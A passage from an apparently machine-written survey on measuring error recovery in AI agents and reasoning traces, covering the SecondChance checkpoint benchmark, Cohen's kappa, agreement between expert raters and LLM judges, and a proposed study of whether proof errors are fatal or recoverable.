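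Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, do this for agents that use software tools, some of them while talking with a simulated customer. They collected 4,568 attempts at tasks by ten open-weight models. A program flagged changes that departed from the expected result, such as a wrong value in a database. After an AI scan and individual review of the doubtful cases, they had 129 checkpoints. Each one restores the task and the conversation to their state immediately after one error, with no other detected error left to repair.

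The errors come from both failed and successful attempts, and decisive-error labels can't cover the successful ones. Successful attempts matter because an agent can complete a task and still leave damage behind. In one of the three test environments, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place. In some cases that error was a duplicate payment.

Twelve models resumed from the checkpoints under four conditions:

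- *Unaided*: the model gets no help.
- *Notified*: a message says that an earlier action was a mistake.
- *Localized*: the message also names the action.
- *Plan-assisted*: the model gets a description of the error and advice on repairing it.

A complete recovery requires the model to correct the error, leave protected data intact and finish the task. If there is a customer, the model must also achieve the customer's goal, follow company policy, make no false claims and tell the customer about the error. The table gives results for five of the models, as percentages of runs.

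| Model | Corrected, unaided | Fully recovered, unaided | Corrected, with plan | Fully recovered, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 21 | 16 | 43 | 27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3 | 3 | 16 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2 | 1 | 12 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 19 | 5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 1 | 14 | 3 |
| All 12 models | 2 | 2 | 11 | 5 |

The two GPT models ran on only 75 of the checkpoints, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with the rest. Each model made only one attempt per checkpoint and condition, usually continuing from another model's work. The rates describe this selection of errors and are weak evidence of how often agents recover in general.

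Most models gained almost nothing from being told which action was wrong. In the customer-service tasks, agents corrected the error in 9 of 455 runs without help, 14 when told its location, and 54 when given a plan. A perfectly accurate label for the decisive step would therefore do little to help most of these agents during a task unless it came with advice on what to do next.

Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues tried to establish whether the available tools could correct each error. They carried out a working correction for 57 checkpoints, proved from the environment's code that none existed for 15, and left the other 57 undecided. No model corrected any of the 15. Every model also failed under every condition on 12 of the 57 checkpoints with a known correction.

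Unlike a success rate alone, this separates an error that the agent failed to fix from one that nobody could have fixed. In one of the impossible cases, a customer asked to add a company's stock to a watchlist, and the agent bought a share instead. The system can cancel an order but can't delete it, so no action restores the original records. A customer might be satisfied with a cancellation, so "impossible" here depends on how strictly the test defines a correction.

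For 30 of the checkpoints, the team also traced how long the error remained correctable. In nine cases, the erroneous action itself made correction impossible. In 14, the agent could still have corrected the error at the end of the trace, and the other seven were unclear. No error was known to become permanent between those two points, so for these tasks the useful distinction is between errors that an agent must prevent and errors that it can still correct at the end.

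Another experiment closely resembles the rerun in the definition of K. At 18 checkpoints, the test program made the correction itself, added it to the history and let ten models continue. Their completion rate was 44 percentage points higher than in unaided runs, so a single correction often turned failure into success, but far from always. Most of the remaining failures were probably due to the difficulty of the tasks, since the same models did no better when they started from the beginning. In 20 of the 180 runs, the model later undid the correction.

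## Whether raters and methods agree

Two people could check every sum in Solution B, find the same mistakes and still label it differently. One might count the addition slip as repaired at step 4, while the other doesn't because the new total is still wrong. One might call the double count fatal because it ruins the answer, and the other might call it recoverable because writing "− 15" fixes it. An agreement figure therefore means little unless one knows which question the raters were answering:

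- Is this step wrong?
- Which step contains the first error?
- Did a later step repair the error?
- Was the error fatal?

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases that two raters label the same way. This percentage can mislead when one label is much more common than the other, because raters who nearly always choose the common label will often agree by chance.

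Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let p_o be the observed share of agreements, and let p_e be the share one would expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the invented example below, two raters label 100 errors as fatal or recoverable, once when fatal errors are rare and once when they are common.

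| | Fatal errors rare | Fatal errors common |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say fatal | 1 | 46 |
| Only rater A says fatal | 4 | 4 |
| Only rater B says fatal | 4 | 4 |
| Both raters say recoverable | 91 | 46 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |

In an example where fatal errors are rare, two raters each call five of 100 errors fatal. They agree on 92% of the errors, but 91 of those 92 agreements are on errors that both considered minor. Of the nine errors that at least one rater called fatal, both called only one fatal. The agreement expected by chance is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, or 90.5%.

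Kappa also depends on the mix of cases, so the same two raters can get different kappas on different samples. The four counts are more informative than either summary.

### What the published figures compare

The table lists the main published figures and the question each one answers.

| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the First Error* | Raters with an LLM judge whose label they had seen | 96.3% (o1), 72.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 66.8% (GPT-4o) | Is the step wrong? |
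| Zheng and colleagues | Three experts with each other | All three agreed on 54% of faulty and 88% of faultless solutions | Where is the first error? |
| Jia and Mu | Two annotators with each other | κ = 0.93 | Did the model follow, ignore or correct an inserted error? |
| Jia and Mu | The same two annotators | κ = 1.00 | Was the final answer wrong? |
| *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* | A language model with experts | κ = 0.81 over all steps, 0.59 averaged over categories | What kind of reasoning does the step contain? |
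| Kong and colleagues | An automatic grader with experts, both using a reference annotation | 96.7% | Does a review of a proof match the reference? |

The percentages for Zheng and colleagues are weighted averages over their four problem sets. Only the rows for Zheng and colleagues and for Jia and Mu compare people with each other.

### Accepting a judge's label

The raters in *Beyond the First Error* had bachelor's or graduate degrees and received training on the judge's instructions. For each step they saw the problem, the right answer, and the judge's label and reasons. They marked the label correct only if they found both the label and the reasons acceptable.

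The 96.3% for o1 measures how often raters accepted its labels and explanations, not how often they reached the same labels independently. A rater who has just read a fluent explanation is more likely to accept the label than to arrive at it alone, which raises the figure. Requiring the explanation to be acceptable too lowers it, because a right label with a bad explanation counts as wrong. The first effect is probably larger, but measuring by how much would require raters to label the steps before seeing the judge's answer.

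GPT-4o's figure is less impressive than it looks. On the same test set, one PRM accepted 99.4% of the right steps, and 61.3% of the steps it accepted were right, so right steps made up at most 62% of the set. If the true share was close to 62%, a judge that called every step right would have done nearly as well as GPT-4o.

All three judges date from 2024. The results of Kong and colleagues allow a rough estimate of agreement for newer models, though on whole proofs rather than single steps. If 40% to 60% of their proofs were valid, the acceptance and rejection rates imply a kappa with the experts of about 0.5 for GPT-5.5 and 0.3 to 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.8.

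The calculation suggests that the 96.3% is a poor guide to how well a current model would agree with experts on difficult material. It doesn't mean that newer models are worse judges than o1, because the proofs were much harder than the problems o1 judged, and the team had selected proofs on which a verifier's verdicts varied. The experts also had to give their own verdicts instead of approving or rejecting the model's, although they too had seen assessments by language models.

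### Locating the first error

Zheng and colleagues assigned each ProcessBench solution to three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics. If the three didn't give the same answer, the team added a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth, until three agreed. It discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed. The table gives the percentage of retained solutions that needed three, four or five experts.

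| Problem set | Faulty, three experts | Faulty, four | Faulty, five | Faultless, three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7 | 21.3 | 12.1 | 95.9 |
| MATH | 59.4 | 24.4 | 16.2 | 91.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8 | 24.1 | 23.1 | 85.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 80.1 |

Agreement falls as the problems get harder, and it is always lower for faulty solutions than for correct ones. Faulty solutions get lower agreement partly because experts who find an error must also choose the same step, out of five to nine on average, while experts who find no error can give only one answer. The figures don't separate disagreements about whether there was an error from disagreements only about where it was. They also count a difference of one step the same as a difference of seven.

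The table overstates agreement because it leaves out the discarded solutions, which made up about 30% of the total. If nearly all of those were discarded for disagreement, the first three experts agreed on only about 46% of all solutions.

Two experts chosen at random from the first three gave the same answer an estimated between about 50% and 64% of the time. There are three agreeing pairs when all three experts agree, one when they split two to one, and none when all three differ. If a dataset had only one expert per solution, a second expert would have placed many of its labels elsewhere.

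The team gave these experts reference solutions after annotators reported that they hesitated when they weren't sure of the right approach, which made them slower and less accurate. Without the solutions, agreement would probably have been even lower.

Agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is right. In fewer than 1% of cases, three experts agreed that a solution had no error although its final answer was wrong. Most of these cases involved olympiad-level problems. The team could detect and discard them because the problems had known answers, but in a proof such a mistake would go unnoticed.

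### Recognizing a repair

Jia and Mu come closest to measuring independent agreement about repairs. Two annotators classified the same 500 continuations, working from separately shuffled files that did not show the judge's labels. They didn't discuss the cases until both had finished. Under the written criteria, a continuation with the right answer counted as a correction if the text showed that the model had detected the inserted error, and as a bypass otherwise.

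The annotators agreed on 487 of the 500 continuations (97.4%), with a kappa of 0.93. That kappa implies they would have agreed on about 64% by chance, a high rate because most of the continuations were bypasses. Twelve of the 13 disagreements were between bypass and correction.

This is a strong result because the judge had given conflicting labels to 300 of the 500 continuations under four versions of its prompt. Clear rules evidently settle many cases that look ambiguous. However, the annotators already knew which step contained the error. Someone labeling an ordinary trace has to find the error and then decide whether a later step repaired it, and two raters who find different errors can't agree on the repair. All the continuations also came from one small model.

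The LLM judge agreed with the annotators much less often than they agreed with each other. Its labels matched theirs on 76.0% of the continuations, and the rate ranged from 98.6% on grade-school problems to 61.6% on BIG-Bench Hard. In most of the mismatches, the judge labeled a continuation a correction and both annotators labeled it a bypass, as in the not(True) example.

Agreement with the annotators depended heavily on the prompt. On 419 continuations, it was 84.2% for the version that required an explicit correction, 63.0% for the original version, and 20.3% for the version with the strictest test for a bypass.

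The judge model was the same each time, so an agreement figure describes the judge and its prompt together. Agreement also depends on the sample. In an earlier pilot, the judge agreed with one annotator on 91% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, but that figure came from 23 easy continuations, and the larger study did not reproduce it.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* addresses a related but different question by sorting steps into 17 categories of reasoning. Four are kinds of reflection: checking for errors, considering what would have happened otherwise, explaining a success or failure, and changing strategy. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned most of the labels. Its kappa with the experts was 0.81 over all steps but 0.59 when every category counted equally, because agreement was lower in rare categories.

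Two of those rare categories are explaining a failure and considering alternatives. This is a problem for studying repairs, because a step that explains why an earlier one failed is among the best signs of a real correction. The experts, who were the paper's authors, corrected labels that the model had already filled in, which probably raised the agreement. The categories also describe what a step is meant to do, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show whether a repair worked.

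DeltaBench could have provided better evidence, because its annotators judged whether each reflection in a long trace was correct. He and colleagues assigned three annotators and two reviewers to each trace, and five more people made spot checks. Different groups labeled some of the same traces, and the researchers calculated a consistency rate and required revisions when it was too low. But their account of quality control doesn't give the rate, and a rate calculated after revisions would be higher than the annotators' initial agreement.

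### Deciding whether an error was fatal

In Jia and Mu's study, an inserted error counts as propagated if the final answer was wrong. The annotators therefore had to compare two answers, not decide whether the error caused the failure, so their perfect kappa doesn't show that they agreed about which errors were fatal.

The 96.7% reported by Kong and colleagues is how often an automatic grader and people agreed on whether a model's review of a proof matched the experts' annotation. Both were given the errors the experts had called fatal, so the figure doesn't measure agreement about which errors are fatal either. It shows that the grader can detect whether a review matches the annotation, but not whether a second expert would have written the same annotation.

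Their protocol calls for discussion of uncertain cases but gives no rate of agreement between experts who worked separately. No project in the table reports having two people independently sort the same proof errors into fatal and recoverable, so it is unknown how reproducible that distinction is, even though it is central to the benchmark.

Labels for decisive errors raise the same problem. The Who&When experts settled their disagreements by discussion, so the final labels don't show how contested each case was. If two experts working alone chose the same step only 70% of the time, TrajDebug's 48% on the short traces would be much closer to human performance than it appears.

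### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from how the trace is divided. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, about 18% of paragraphs contained more than one kind of reasoning. Splitting 100 traces into sentences instead of paragraphs raised the share of units with a single label from 73% to 89%, but produced 63% more units. Zheng and colleagues avoided part of the problem by having a language model redraw the boundaries before annotation so that each step held one complete piece of reasoning. All raters then had the same steps, though a step could still contain both an error and its correction.

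Raters also differ on how much of an error a later step has to fix. For step 4 of the running example, one rater might require only a correct sum of the multiples of 5, another a correct total, and a third a correct final answer. The first would count the slip as repaired in both solutions, the second would wait until step 5 to do so, and the third would never count it as repaired in Solution B. A written rule would settle these differences, which don't come from a lack of mathematical skill.

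Showing raters the right answer helps them find errors that they would otherwise miss. A rater who knows that the answer is 98 will keep searching Solution B until they find the double count. But the same rater may read Solution A less critically because it ends correctly. Two raters can then agree for the wrong reason, if they both treat a right answer as evidence that the steps were sound.

A rater's skill matters most for proofs. In the earlier example of the false lemma that every continuous function is bounded, a rater who knows the weaker lemma can see that the error is easy to fix, while one who doesn't may think it is fatal. They would label the error differently even though both found it and understood the definitions. Two weak raters might also agree that the error is fatal, so agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is right.

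### A small study that would measure agreement

The most useful study would have two experts independently label the same errors as fatal or recoverable. Its size depends on how common fatal errors are in the sample. For n errors, the standard error of kappa is approximately

√(p_o(1 − p_o)/n)/(1 − p_e).

The table applies this formula to a kappa of 0.6.

| Share of fatal errors | Errors labeled | 95% interval for kappa |
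|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0.44 to 0.76 |
| 50% | 200 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.32 to 0.88 |
| 5% | 1,300 | 0.49 to 0.71 |

A balanced sample of 200 errors is therefore about as informative as an unbalanced sample of 1,300. The proofs of Kong and colleagues would be a convenient source, because their existing labels could help in selecting 100 fatal and 100 recoverable errors. Each error should come from a different proof, since errors in the same proof aren't independent. Including about 50 proofs without errors would keep the experts from assuming that every proof contains an error.

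The study could then proceed as follows:

1. Each expert reads all 250 proofs alone, without the existing labels or any model's assessment, and marks every wrong step. This measures agreement on whether steps are wrong and where the first error is.
2. Both experts receive the same list of 200 selected errors and label each one as fatal, recoverable or not an error. They write out a correction for every error they call recoverable.
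3. Where only one expert chose "recoverable", the other checks the correction.

The last stage distinguishes two causes of disagreement. If the second expert accepts the correction and changes the label, they probably overlooked an easy fix. If they accept the correction but still call the error fatal, the definitions are unclear.

Proofs contain few repaired errors, so studying repair requires a second sample of long traces, half of them with a repaired error. The experts could label these traces without the answer key, then see the key and revise their labels. The number of revised labels would measure how much knowing the answer affects their judgments.

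Two readings of 250 proofs would cost a modest $30,000 at four times the roughly $15 per trace that DeltaBench paid. Developers could then run LLM judges on the same errors and compare each judge's kappa with an expert to the kappa between experts. If the experts reach 0.6, a judge with a kappa of 0.55 would agree with an expert nearly as well as another expert does, but it would be clearly worse if they reach 0.9.
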